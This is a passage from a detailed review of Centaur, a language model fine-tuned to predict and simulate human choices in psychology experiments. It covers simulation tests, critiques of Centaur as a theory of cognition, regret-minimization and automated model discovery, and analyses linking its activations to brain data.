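Binz and colleagues call open-loop simulation a much stronger test than prediction, and they report three such tests of Centaur.

One simulation used the horizon task, which consists of many short games with two slot machines. In each game, the experimenter dictates the first four choices, and the participant then has either one free choice or six. Participants with six free choices can benefit from trying the less familiar machine, because they have time to use what they learn. Simulated participants earned 54.12 points on average, and real ones earned 52.78. The two groups also had a similar information bonus, which is the extra value a player seems to place on the machine they know less about. Many language models show no such bonus.

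Binz and colleagues supported the comparison of rewards with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. With a margin of 3 points, the test was significant (P = 0.02). But the standard deviation among people was only 2.90 points, so a simulator could differ from the average person by a standard deviation and still count as equivalent. The observed difference of 1.34 points is a Cohen's d of about 0.46, close to a medium effect.

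The two-step task, which separates planning ahead from repeating whatever was rewarded, was more informative. Centaur's simulated participants, like the human ones, included pure planners, pure repeaters and some who combined the two strategies. A simulator that gave every participant the average mixture would have hidden these groups, as Newell warned.

In a social prediction game, participants guessed what other players would do in four economic games. Some of the other players' choices came from people and some from an artificial agent with matched statistics. Centaur correctly predicted 64% of the human choices but only 35% of the agent's, and Binz and colleagues say this mirrors the original human results. The gap is useful evidence because a model that was simply good at finding patterns might have learned to predict the agent as well. It doesn't show whether Centaur and the participants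 made their mistakes on the same trials.

### Reversals, exploration and card sorting

Namazova and colleagues judged Centaur by the standard of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is useful to biologists even though it doesn't model how proteins physically fold. They argue that a simulated participant likewise doesn't have to explain anything, but does have to behave realistically. They tested whether Centaur does so in three tasks, with assistant versions of Llama for comparison.

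Their reversal-learning task had 100 trials, with the reversal after trial 50, and they simulated it 32 times. Centaur changed machines less clearly than it should have. In some runs it settled on the first machine after a few trials and never switched, and in others it switched back and forth seemingly at random. The 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant predicted the reference choices less well than Centaur did, but its simulated sessions showed a more realistic reversal.

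Namazova and colleagues generated the reference choices with a Rescorla–Wagner learner (α = 0.5, β = 2.5 and starting values of 0.5) rather than collecting them from people. When the learner's values match the true odds of 0.8 and 0.2, it picks the better machine about 82% of the time. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained on human behavior to reverse as fast or as fully as this learner does. The runs in which Centaur never adapted are still a bad sign, since people normally adapt. But without human data from the same version of the task, nobody can tell how many participants would also have failed to adapt, or whether Centaur's average reversal was too weak.

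For the horizon task, Namazova and colleagues did use human data, simulating a session for each of 31 participants from the original study with the games that participant had played. In games with six free choices, people pick the better machine more often as the game goes on, because they explore first and then use what they have learned. Centaur showed no comparable rise, and the number of free choices did not affect its behavior the way it affects people's. Yet Centaur had been trained on data from this task and predicted real participants' choices in it well.

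In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants match cards to four key cards by color, shape or number, without being told which rule applies. A card with one blue cross, for example, goes with the single red triangle by number, the yellow crosses by shape and the blue balls by color. After each choice, the participant sees the feedback "REPEAT" or "SWITCH", and the rule occasionally changes. People sometimes stick with a rule after feedback that it is wrong (a perseveration error) or abandon one after feedback that it is right (a set-loss error).

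Centaur made many more errors of both kinds than people did. A cognitive model designed for the test did better at both prediction and simulation. But Namazova and colleagues had fitted that model to 80% of the 375 participants in the same experiment, while Centaur had no data from it. The comparison is fair for a psychologist choosing a simulator for an established test. A new experiment would have no data for fitting the cognitive model, but Centaur's sessions would still contain too many errors.

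### Why the two horizon results differ

Both groups simulated Centaur on the horizon task. Binz and colleagues compared total reward and the overall size of the information bonus, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed within a game and differed between short and long games.

A simulator can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose people choose the better machine on 65% of first free choices, rising steadily to 85% on the sixth, while a simulator chooses it 75% of the time throughout. Both average 75%, so they would earn about the same. Likewise, a simulator with the same moderate information bonus in every game could match people's average bonus, even though people explore more in long games than short ones.

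The two results are therefore compatible, but Namazova and colleagues' result matters more to a psychologist because the task was designed to measure how exploration depends on the number of choices left. Schlegelmilch and Dome's regression also got this effect wrong. Differences in prompts or in how the two groups ran Centaur could also have contributed to the different results. Applying both analyses to the same simulated sessions would settle whether they did.

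### Memory span and response times

The most obviously inhuman behavior comes from tests by Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), they argue that Centaur has not faced severe tests and has none of the basic limits of human cognition, so it behaves in wildly implausible ways when given simple experimental manipulations or absurd instructions. They add that even a realistic simulation would not amount to an explanation.

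A *Science* news story by O'Grady (2025), *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, describes two of the tests. In a test of short-term memory, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. In a test of reaction time, Bowers and colleagues could prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond, far faster than anyone can press a key.

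The memory result follows from how language models work. A participant has to remember the digits, but a model still has them in its input when it answers. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* makes this point about language models in general and adds that limits could still appear when a task requires manipulating the information as well as keeping it.

Centaur fails this test even though Psych-101 includes a digit-span experiment on which it predicted new participants better than the baseline did. People repeat short lists mostly correctly, so copying the list predicts their answers well. Copying goes wrong only when the list is much longer than a person could remember, and such lists are probably rare in the training data. Schlegelmilch and Dome described this problem of extrapolation, which a test on held-out participants from the same experiment would not reveal.

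The response-time result has a different cause. The sample transcripts from Psych-101 contain no response times, so Centaur had little chance to learn how long people take to respond. Any time it writes probably comes from the prompt and from Llama's general knowledge. The 1-millisecond responses don't contradict the earlier analysis based on Hick's law, which didn't involve asking Centaur for a time, but they mean researchers can't simply have Centaur report response times.

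These two failures mainly affect studies of memory limits and speed. For example, a psychologist might want to find the list length at which people recall the whole list correctly about half the time. Centaur would be useless for this if it recalled every list perfectly. Studies of choices between gambles depend much less on such limits.

### Counting reproduced effects

A handful of tasks gives little basis for judging a simulator meant for any experiment that can be described in words. Binz and Schulz (2026), two leaders of the Centaur project, have since tried a broader test with a new model, CORE, in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*. They write that reproducing known effects in simulation is as important as fitting choices. CORE is a network of stacked memories with about 450,000 parameters, trained on 137 experiments from Psych-201.

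AI agents wrote a simulator for each experiment and a script that tested for the main effects in the original paper. Each simulation had as many participants as the original study, up to 1,000. An effect counted as reproduced if it was statistically significant in the reported direction or, where the paper had predicted no effect, if it was not significant. CORE reproduced 50 of 67 effects, including all 11 in exploration but only 7 of 12 in language and social judgment. It did not reproduce a sign of planning in one of three two-step experiments.

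Even a perfect simulator would miss some effects by chance. Six of CORE's 17 misses were in the right direction but not significant. For some of these, new samples drawn from the original human data reproduced the effect only 65% to 85% of the time. CORE had an advantage, though, because it had trained on other sessions from the experiments it simulated, so its results don't show how well it would simulate a new experiment.

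Binz and Schulz also removed parts of the model and repeated the test. The NLLs in this table come from dividing their totals by the 597,873 test choices:

| Version of CORE | NLL per choice | Effects reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.44 | 50 of 67 |
| Without forgetting | 0.46 | 42 of 67 |
| One layer instead of six | 0.60 | 22 of 67 |

Removing forgetting raised the NLL by only about 0.02, but the model reproduced eight fewer effects. Most of the lost effects depended on information about the current trial or context, such as how the features of a gamble influence whether people take it. Across the three versions, models that predicted better also simulated better, but a difference in NLL that looks negligible can accompany the loss of effects a psychologist cares about. The paper gives these counts only for CORE and its variants, so we can't infer from them how many effects Centaur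 would reproduce.

### What simulated participants are good for

Binz and colleagues suggested that psychologists could use Centaur to find the design with the largest effect or to work out how many participants a study needs. The second use is more demanding because the simulated effect must be the right size. A study needs roughly 16/d² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between them, where d is Cohen's d. If the true effect is 0.5, that is 64 people per group. If the simulator halves the effect, the estimate rises to 256, and if it doubles the effect, the estimate falls to 16, which is far too few. Namazova and colleagues found that the main effect in the horizon task was missing from Centaur's simulations, so a psychologist relying on them might abandon an experiment that would have worked.

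Comparing designs is somewhat easier, since a simulator could get every effect size wrong and still rank the designs correctly. Estimating a noise ceiling, the use Oh and Gobet propose for their smaller models, doesn't require simulation, because the model only has to predict choices from real histories. A failure to generate a realistic session on its own therefore doesn't affect the estimate.

An imperfect simulator may also be good enough to use in searching for theories. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* with a system called AutoCog. The group includes members of the original Centaur team and Younes Strittmatter, who co-authored the critique by Namazova and colleagues. In each of 25 cycles, language-model agents designed two experiments to distinguish between two rival theories, Centaur simulated 25 participants for each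 experiment, and the agents rewrote whichever theory fitted worse.

The participants chose between two products described by up to five ratings of different reliability. According to one starting theory, take-the-best, people decide by the most reliable rating on which the products differ. According to the other, tallying, they choose the product that wins on more ratings. In the most successful new theory, people check the ratings in order of reliability and may stop at a large enough difference. If they don't stop, they weigh all the ratings together.

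The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people. The table converts their mean squared errors into a typical error in the predicted share of people choosing a product:

| Theory | Source | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Tallying | Starting theory | 40 |
| Take-the-best | Starting theory | 33 |
| Second-best new theory | Search with Centaur | 18 |
| Best new theory | Search with Centaur | 14 |
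| Two other theories | Search with human participants | 13 |

The theories from the search with people had an advantage because that search had used these same ten experiments. The best theory found with Centaur still came close.

Jagadish and colleagues argue that this is compatible with the earlier criticisms. A simulator used to choose between two theories only has to be realistic in the respects in which they differ, whereas estimating an effect size requires more precision. They also chose a favorable task, which closely resembles one in Psych-101 and has independent trials and no feedback. It therefore could not expose problems with learning from payoffs over a session, such as those in the reversal and horizon tasks.

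The result comes from a single run on one kind of task, and the agents proposing the theories could draw on what they had learned from the psychological literature. Repeating the search with a less human-like simulator would help show how much Centaur contributed. The agents could also discover a theory of Centaur's quirks instead of human behavior, and comparing theories on simulated data can't detect this. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), which proposes running much of psychological research on simulated participants, therefore calls for continual calibration against held-out human data. Jagadish and colleagues suggest using Centaur early in a search and switching to people once the theories make similar predictions or the experiments move away from the training data.

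## Whether prediction explains behavior

The AutoCog study used Centaur's simulated choices to produce a theory that a psychologist can read in a few sentences, but nobody can read Centaur's 70 billion parameters this way. Cognitive scientists disagree about whether the model nevertheless explains anything about the mind.

Binz and colleagues argue that psychologists need one integrated theory instead of many narrow ones, because the mind copes with every kind of task. They see Centaur as a step toward that theory. In their view, building a model that can predict and simulate behavior in any domain is important progress, and the next step is to translate that model into a unified theory. Orr, Cranford and colleagues note in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that the 2024 preprint went further and called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, a claim the *Nature* article tempered.

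Binz and colleagues also cite an old proposal for a "cognitive decathlon", in which rival models of the mind compete across ten experiments. By their count, Centaur has won the equivalent of 16 decathlons. But each of the competing models was designed for one kind of task. Orr and colleagues point out that none was built in a cognitive architecture such as Soar or ACT-R, so Centaur has not yet been compared with the other candidates for a unified theory.

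Some theorists would require theories to predict behavior broadly. Popov (2023) proposes that psychologists should accept a theory of memory only when it makes precise predictions about individuals in any new memory task, with no parameters refitted to that task. No current cognitive model comes close to this. Centaur's critics mostly agree that prediction matters but deny that it is enough.

### Same choices, different processes

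Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, accuse Centaur's supporters of an "ascription fallacy", which means inferring from human-like behavior that a system works like a human. (In Greek myth, the Lapiths fought the centaurs.) Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many different processes can produce the same choices.
2. Fine-tuning pushed Centaur to match people's choices, whatever process it used to do so.
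3. A close match is therefore to be expected whether or not Centaur works like a person, so the match alone can't show that it does.

An airplane flies without flapping its wings, and its success doesn't explain how birds fly.

Xie's simulated participants show that the first premise is a practical problem. The fine-tuned Llama predicted their choices almost as well as the rule that had generated them, and the model and the rule diverged only when Xie altered the payoffs. The example also shows a limit of the argument. Altering the conditions revealed a difference that ordinary sessions could hardly detect, so a model that matched people in both would have much stronger evidence in its favor.

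Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that general-purpose language models can score well on the two-step task. They gave five models a file about the task and estimated each model's choice probabilities by asking it for every decision 150 times. The average NLLs ranged from 0.54 to 0.58, fairly close to Centaur's 0.51 on the magic-carpet version. However, the file listed which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, which no participant could know before choosing. When the researchers removed this information, the NLLs of the two models they retested rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about the level of guessing. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary language models can match Centaur. It does illustrate the first premise, since a system that looks up the outcomes in advance can score almost as well as Centaur by a process that no participant could have used.

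They also rated Centaur's "cognitive plausibility" on this task. Half of the rating depends on whether the model's structure follows theories of how people do the task, a quarter on its range of abilities, and a quarter on how well it matches human behavior:

0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 ≈ 0.42

The structure score is low because, in their judgment, Centaur meets only one of four requirements. It keeps information available between a choice and its outcome. But it doesn't learn step by step from feedback, explicitly calculate where each spaceship is likely to go, or have a human-like limit on memory.

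The memory limit is clearly missing, but the other two verdicts are open to question. Da Pelo and colleagues say that Centaur doesn't learn during the task because its parameters stay fixed. But a Rescorla–Wagner learner's parameters also stay fixed while its values change, much as Centaur's activations change as the transcript grows. Researchers would have to examine those activations to find out whether they encode anything like values or the spaceships' usual destinations, but this rating is based on the model's general design. The requirements also come from the standard account of how people do the two-step task, so a high score would show agreement with that account, which could be wrong.

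### Theories that rule things out

Orr and colleagues think a unified theory of cognition, in Newell's sense, has to combine mechanisms described in cognitive terms, such as a store of facts or a procedure for selecting the next action. Because Centaur specifies no such mechanisms, they conclude that in its current form it cannot lead to a unified theory, and that it is on the way to a unified model of behavior without cognition.

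If a theory must have mechanisms of this kind, the conclusion follows for the current version of Centaur. Centaur does have some internal process that turns a transcript into a prediction, but psychologists don't yet have a description of it that they can use. Binz and colleagues suggest looking inside the model for ideas about how people process information, then testing those ideas in new experiments. The two groups therefore disagree more about whether anyone can extract a theory from Centaur than about what it is now.

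Orr and colleagues also argue that a theory has to rule something out. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to retrieve as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. They think Centaur could reproduce either pattern, because a transformer can learn almost any regularity in its data. They also ask what psychologists would learn if Centaur's predictions were no better than chance. The fault could lie in the training data, the fine-tuning method, the transformer design or any of the 70 billion parameters, and none of these is a claim about the mind. For this reason, their title borrows the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's complaint that an idea was "not even wrong".

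This objection applies better to the training method than to the finished model. The same method could probably fit data from imaginary people whose memories improve with age, so its success is weak evidence about human memory in particular. But the released Centaur has fixed parameters and makes definite predictions, and some have been wrong, such as those about long lists of digits. These errors are hard to follow up because they don't point to a specific psychological assumption. When a Rescorla–Wagner model fails, by contrast, a psychologist can ask whether people learn at different rates from wins and losses.

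Orr and colleagues also question whether people and Centaur are doing the same task. In the go/no-go experiment, participants saw colors on a screen and had to respond quickly, while Centaur receives sentences about "colour1" and "colour2". Unlike the samples printed in the *Nature* article, these transcripts include response times, but the times are outside the brackets and so don't count toward the training loss. People have not taken the text version, so nobody knows whether they would behave the same way in it. Testing them on it could settle this, and would matter most for tasks that depend on perception or speed.

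Bowers and colleagues make three objections, two of which a better model could answer. One is that Centaur has not passed severe tests, which a model would probably fail if it were wrong about the mind. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) recounts that Bowers had already called for such tests of image-recognition networks in 2023. Bowers and colleagues found remarkably weak evidence that these networks recognize objects much as people do, though many researchers supposed so because the networks are about as accurate as people. Average NLL is not a severe test. Centaur predicted choices in the horizon task well, but its simulated choices did not show the effect the task was designed to measure.

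The second objection is that Centaur lacks basic human limits, such as those on memory span. The third, according to Bowers and colleagues, is that even if Centaur behaved like a person in every test, it would be unclear what psychologists had learned, because psychology's main goal is to develop theories that explain behavior. Researchers could use a perfect simulator as an extra source of participants for experiments, but its behavior would need explaining as much as human behavior does.

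### Measuring what a theory misses

Oh and Gobet accept much of this criticism of their own models. They write that models trained on Psych-101 are not theories in the sense that Soar and ACT-R are, because the models don't specify a mechanism. The psychologist and economist Herbert Simon called reproducing behavior alone "explanation from the outside". Oh and Gobet see these models as tools for estimating the noise ceiling, and so for measuring how much predictable behavior a theory has yet to explain.

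The estimate is more useful for single choices than as an average. Scientific regret minimization, a method that Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths introduced in 2020, compares a readable theory with a more accurate but unreadable model, one choice at a time:

regret = ln P(choice, according to the accurate model) − ln P(choice, according to the theory)

Suppose a theory assigns a probability of only 10% to a participant's choice. If the accurate model also assigns it 10%, the regret is zero, and the theorist can ignore the choice because it was probably noise. If the accurate model assigns it 95%, the regret is 2.25, so the choice was predictable and the theory is missing something. The theorist looks for a pattern in the choices with the highest regret and revises the theory to fit it.

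### Two products and four experts

Binz and colleagues tried this method with Centaur as the accurate model. Their example is the main evidence that Centaur can help psychologists explain behavior. Participants chose between two products. Four experts had each rated both products as positive (1) or negative (0), and the validity of their ratings ranged from 90% for expert 1 to 60% for expert 4.

The original study considered three strategies. In each, a product's score is the sum of the weights of the experts who rated it positively, and a softmax turns the scores into choice probabilities:

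| Strategy | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-additive | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Equal weighting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take-the-best | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

With the take-the-best weights, each expert outweighs all the less valid ones together, so the most valid expert who rated the products differently decides.

The researchers first gave transcripts of the experiment to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and asked it to explain the choices. They picked one of its explanations, which was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the most valid expert if there is a tie. Then they wrote this rule as equations and fitted it to each test participant separately.

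They compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here L is the probability the model gave to all the observed choices together, and k is the number of fitted parameters. A lower AIC is better, and each extra parameter adds 2 points. For example, if a one-parameter model gives a typical probability of 70% to each of 50 choices, its AIC is 37.7. A second parameter that raised this probability to 71% would not be worth adding, because the AIC would rise to 38.2.

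DeepSeek-R1's rule had an AIC of 181.7, which was better than all three original strategies but much worse than Centaur's 72.5. To find out what the rule was missing, Binz and colleagues inspected the ten choices with the highest regret. Here is one of the six they published:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A (chosen) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Product B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

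The rule predicts B, which has three positive ratings to A's two. But the participant chose A, the option the most valid expert favored, as Centaur predicted. In all ten cases, people sided with a more valid expert against the majority.

The researchers concluded that people don't keep the two steps strictly apart. They replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average:

weight of an expert = σ × take-the-best weight + (1 − σ) × equal weight

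At σ = 0.9, the experts' weights are about 1, 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21. Product A then scores 1.21 and B 1.09, so the model favors A. At σ = 0.5, B scores 1.94 and A 1.56, so the model again favors the majority's choice. The revised model has only two parameters, σ and the amount of noise. With both fitted to each participant, it reached an AIC of 71.7, as good as Centaur's.

Binz and colleagues take this as evidence that people combine heuristics instead of following a weighted-additive strategy. But the revised model is also a weighted sum, with weights of 1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ and 1 − 0.875σ. At σ = 0.3 these are 1, 0.85, 0.78 and 0.74, close to the original weighted-additive weights, which are 1, 0.89, 0.78 and 0.67 when rescaled to start at 1. The better fit might mean only that the weights people give the experts vary from person to person, which the original strategies, with their fixed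 weights, did not allow.

Some participants may also always count ratings while others always follow the best expert, with nobody combining the two heuristics. The model can fit the first group with σ near 0 and the second with σ near 1. The AIC alone can't rule this out, but the spread of the fitted σ values would help. AutoCog's later search gives some independent support for a combination, since its best theory of a similar task also mixed following the most reliable rating with weighing all of them.

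### What Centaur added

In this example, Centaur separated predictable choices from probable noise and provided a target score, neither of which the rule's errors alone could do. Without the target of 72.5, the researchers might have stopped at 181.7, since that already beat the published strategies.

The researchers may not have needed Centaur to find the pattern. The six published cases involve only two pairs of products, ignoring which product was on the left, and in both pairs expert 1 disagreed with experts 2 and 3. Because the same pairs recur, a researcher could have counted how often people sided with expert 1. Take-the-best, which predicts all six choices, was already among the original strategies. A useful control would be to give other researchers the rule's largest errors without Centaur's predictions and see whether they arrive at the same revision.

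Binz and colleagues emphasize that regret minimization usually requires a large dataset from the experiment being studied to train an accurate model, whereas Centaur works without one. This experiment had fewer than 100 participants, too few to train a network from scratch. But Centaur's training data included 90% of them, so the example doesn't show that the method would work for an experiment outside Psych-101.

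Centaur's input also included each participant's earlier choices. Xie and Zhu found that without these, Centaur predicted choices between products less accurately than the cognitive models did. High regret may therefore have identified people whom Centaur predicted would follow expert 1 because of their earlier choices, rather than situations in which everyone tends to follow expert 1. These two possibilities require different theories, and a list of ten choices is not enough to distinguish them.

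An accurate model is more useful when situations rarely repeat. Oh and Gobet cite a 2023 study in which Kuperwajs and colleagues trained networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of the board game four-in-a-row. The networks revealed systematic failures in a cognitive model of how people plan, which Oh and Gobet say the raw data alone could not have shown. Because the networks were trained only on this game, the result supports regret minimization in general more than it supports Centaur.

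### Cognitive models written by language models

Regret minimization still requires someone to notice the pattern and write the new equations. In 2025, Rmus and colleagues, a group that includes members of the Centaur team, used a method called GeCCo to give this work to a language model. Without fine-tuning, the language model uses a description of the task to write a cognitive model as a short program with adjustable parameters. According to Oh and Gobet, these programs matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best handcrafted models. Where this holds, a psychologist can inspect every step of a model without giving up accuracy. But each program is written for one task, and Binz and colleagues wanted Centaur to be a single model for all tasks.

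A readable program can also fit well for bad reasons, as Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) argue in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*. It might use an outcome that the participant had not yet seen, or even copy the choice it is supposed to predict. They think that GeCCo and a similar method, CogFunSearch, rely too much on fit. In their own system, DisCo, a language model writes 200 candidate programs per run, using the best ones so far as examples. DisCo then applies two checks:

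- The Validator rejects programs that use information from the future. It corrupts the data from later trials, and a program fails if its current prediction changes.
- The Cleaner looks for parameters that nearly duplicate one another or hardly differ between people, and asks the language model to simplify the program.

Kwon and colleagues tested DisCo on three tasks, using participants whom they had kept out of the search. They scored the programs by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is like the AIC but charges more for each parameter when there are more choices. Lower is again better:

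| Task | Standard model | DisCo, without the standard model as a start | DisCo, starting from the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task | 255.2 | 240.5 | 221.3 |
| Reversal learning with three options | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Recognizing words seen earlier | 61.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

DisCo's programs beat the standard models on average in every row, although the standard model for the two-step task was a simplified version. Existing theory helped the search in that task but seems to have hindered it in the other two.

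When Kwon and colleagues removed the Validator, the programs tended to break the rules about what a participant could know. Their parameters also correlated less consistently with separate measures of the participants' cognition. This second result is useful because those measures were not used to fit the choices. If a parameter really describes something about a person, such as how much they plan ahead, it should also help predict how that person does on other tests.

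## What has been found inside the models

Anyone can read a DisCo program and see how it computes the next choice from past outcomes. To find out how Centaur does this, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers it computes while turning a transcript into a prediction. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this mechanistic interpretability and distinguishes it from behavioral interpretability, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Removing parts of a prompt, for example, is a behavioral method.

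Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether Centaur keeps a running value for each slot machine, as a Rescorla–Wagner learner does. This could mean any of three things:

- The value is readable, so that someone can calculate it from Centaur's activations.
- Centaur uses the value, so that changing it inside the model changes the predicted choice accordingly.
- Centaur works out the value and the choice by the same steps as a person.

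A value can be read from a model's internal activity even if the model doesn't use it, and a model that does use it may still work quite differently from a person.

### Reading a quantity with a probe

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and after each layer every token has its own list of 8,192 activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers that researchers fit to predict some quantity:

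predicted value = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₈₁₉₂h₈₁₉₂ + b

Here the h's are the activations, and the researchers fit the w's and b. To look for the value of machine A, they would run many bandit sessions through the model, calculate the machine's value on each trial with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and fit the probe to some of the sessions. If the probe then predicts the value in the other sessions, the value is readable from the activations.

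Reading a value from the model with a probe doesn't establish that the model uses it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that when several quantities are readable, a probe can't show which one the model relies on. In a bandit task, a machine's value, its latest payoff and the number of times the participant has played it tend to rise and fall together, so a probe for one will partly pick up the others.

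A probe's results also depend on how researchers describe the quantity they are looking for. In models trained on the board game Othello, probes gave different results when researchers labeled the pieces by color than when they labeled them by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was.

### Centaur and brain activity

Binz and colleagues used a similar regression to predict human brain activity from Centaur's activations. Their main analysis used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. The scans came from an earlier study in which 94 people each made 300 choices in the two-step task, presented either with the magic-carpet story or in an abstract form. Centaur had not been trained on either version.

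The analysis had four steps:

1. They recorded Centaur's activations before each choice and after each piece of feedback.
2. They compressed these activations into a smaller set of numbers that kept 95% of the variance, a technique known as principal component analysis.
3. They fitted a regression from these numbers to the average activity in one brain region of one participant, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. Every participant and region had its own regression.
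4. They fitted each regression on two blocks of scanning and tested it on the third, using the correlation between predicted and measured activity.

They repeated this for different layers and for Llama without fine-tuning. Centaur's correlation, averaged over people and regions, peaked at about 0.37, according to Da Pelo and colleagues. This corresponds to roughly 14% of the variance in brain activity. Llama did worse in every layer tested (P ≤ 0.001), and the quantities computed by a conventional cognitive model did much worse than either.

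The significance tests compared 11,374 correlations, one for each of 121 brain regions in each of the 94 people. Regions of the same brain are not independent, so the tests probably underestimate the uncertainty.

Even an untrained network could produce some of the correlation. The text before a choice differs from the text after feedback, so the network's activations would differ too, and a regression could use that difference to predict how people's brain activity differs between the two moments. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) notes that several studies of language have found that untrained models predict brain signals better than chance. For this reason, Binz and colleagues included a transformer of the same design with random parameters. They plotted its correlations beside those of Centaur and Llama but reported no numbers or tests for it in the text.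 Because Llama has the same design as Centaur and receives the same text, these differences in the text can't explain why Centaur did better than Llama.

Centaur's predictions of brain activity were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants pressed the buttons with their right hand. This suggests another explanation, which Binz and colleagues acknowledge. The accuracy may simply reflect Centaur's skill at predicting choices. If its activations contain better information about which button a person is about to press, they should also predict the brain activity that goes with pressing it.

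Centaur also outperformed Llama and the cognitive model in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex. The original study had found reward prediction error signals there, so Centaur's advantage extends beyond movement.

### Reading sentences

The second analysis used brain scans of five people who had each read 1,000 six-word sentences unrelated to any psychology experiment. Binz and colleagues used each model to predict the participants' combined activity in the brain's language network. Both models predicted it best at around layer 20.

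Pooled across layers, Centaur's correlation was only 0.007 higher than Llama's (95% interval 0.0002 to 0.013, P = 0.045), and the difference was not significant in any single layer.

The researchers pooled the layers' results using a meta-analysis, a method designed for combining separate experiments, but every layer's result came from the same five people and the same sentences. If the calculation treated the layers as independent, the interval is too narrow, and its lower end is already almost zero, so the result is weak evidence of an improvement. But the analysis was mainly meant to check whether fine-tuning on psychology experiments had damaged Centaur's match with brain activity in an unrelated setting, and there is no sign that it did.

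### What a better correlation leaves open

Orr and colleagues ask whether Centaur matches brain activity better than Llama only because it predicts behavior better. The brain and the model must both contain information about the task, including the available options and the reward from the last choice. Even if they solve the task by different methods, a regression could use this shared information to predict one from the other. The researchers conclude that Centaur's activations contain only marginally more useful information about brain activity than Llama's.

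The connection between Centaur and the brain is indirect, since each region of each person's brain needed its own regression. The analysis doesn't match parts of Centaur to parts of the brain.

Adding each participant's actual choices and outcomes to the regressions for both models could test whether Centaur's lead comes from its better information about choices and rewards. If the lead disappeared, that information would be enough to explain it. If the lead remained, Centaur's activations would have to contain something else related to brain activity.

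Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show how easily language models can achieve high correlations with brain data. They gave three general-purpose models an example of activity in 14 brain regions, then asked them to write down the activity in each region at every decision. The average correlation with the human data was between 0.86 and 0.93, compared with 0.37 for Centaur, but the two figures measure different things. The first measures which regions are more active than others at a given moment, while Centaur's measures how one region's activity changes over time. A model could score well on the first just by repeating a typical pattern from the example. Da Pelo and colleagues recognize this and don't regard the numbers as comparable. Their test is more useful as a warning about correlations in general than as evidence about Centaur.

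A simpler concern is that a model may match the brain by tracking time or position. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) found that correlations with brain activity were significantly lower when the models' activations lacked information about word position. Schlegelmilch and Dome's predictions from the trial number alone raise the same concern about the two-step task. The concern is less serious for Centaur because its regressions had to predict a whole block of scanning rather than single missing trials. However, a pattern that repeats in every block, such as people tiring toward the end, could still improve the predictions.

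Language researchers also disagree about what such correlations mean. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compared the order of a model's layers with the order of the brain's responses after each word. The two orders matched more closely for larger models and longer contexts, and models with a closer match tended to predict brain activity better (r = 0.54). The match in timing is more informative than a correlation alone because it concerns the order of processing.

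*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reached a more skeptical conclusion from brain scans of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. If models match the brain because both predict upcoming words, the layers that best match the brain should also score highest on a measure of prediction. They did not, and a measure of how much the layers compress information did no better at identifying them. The results fit better with the idea that models and the brain have similar representations, such as those of word meanings, than with the idea that they perform the same computations. Neither study tested Centaur.

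### Features in Llama that track reward

Binz and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders to look inside Centaur, but no study appears to have done so, or to have used probes or interventions to find psychological quantities in it. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) found only limited evidence so far that foundation models of the brain and behavior, including Centaur, capture real mechanisms.

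The closest evidence comes from Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. The group, which includes Binz and Schulz, studied Llama 3 70B, the predecessor of the model that Centaur is based on. They looked for a version of the prediction error that takes future rewards into account:

prediction error = reward + γ × value of the best next option − old value

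The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. When γ = 0, the prediction error is the same as in the Rescorla–Wagner model. Suppose a choice the learner valued at 0.5 earns nothing but leads to a place where the best option is worth 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, so the choice gains value even though it brought no immediate reward.

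Single activations are hard to interpret because each one can take part in encoding several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One layer turns the activations into features, and another turns the features back into activations. Training minimizes:

loss = reconstruction error + β × total activity of the features

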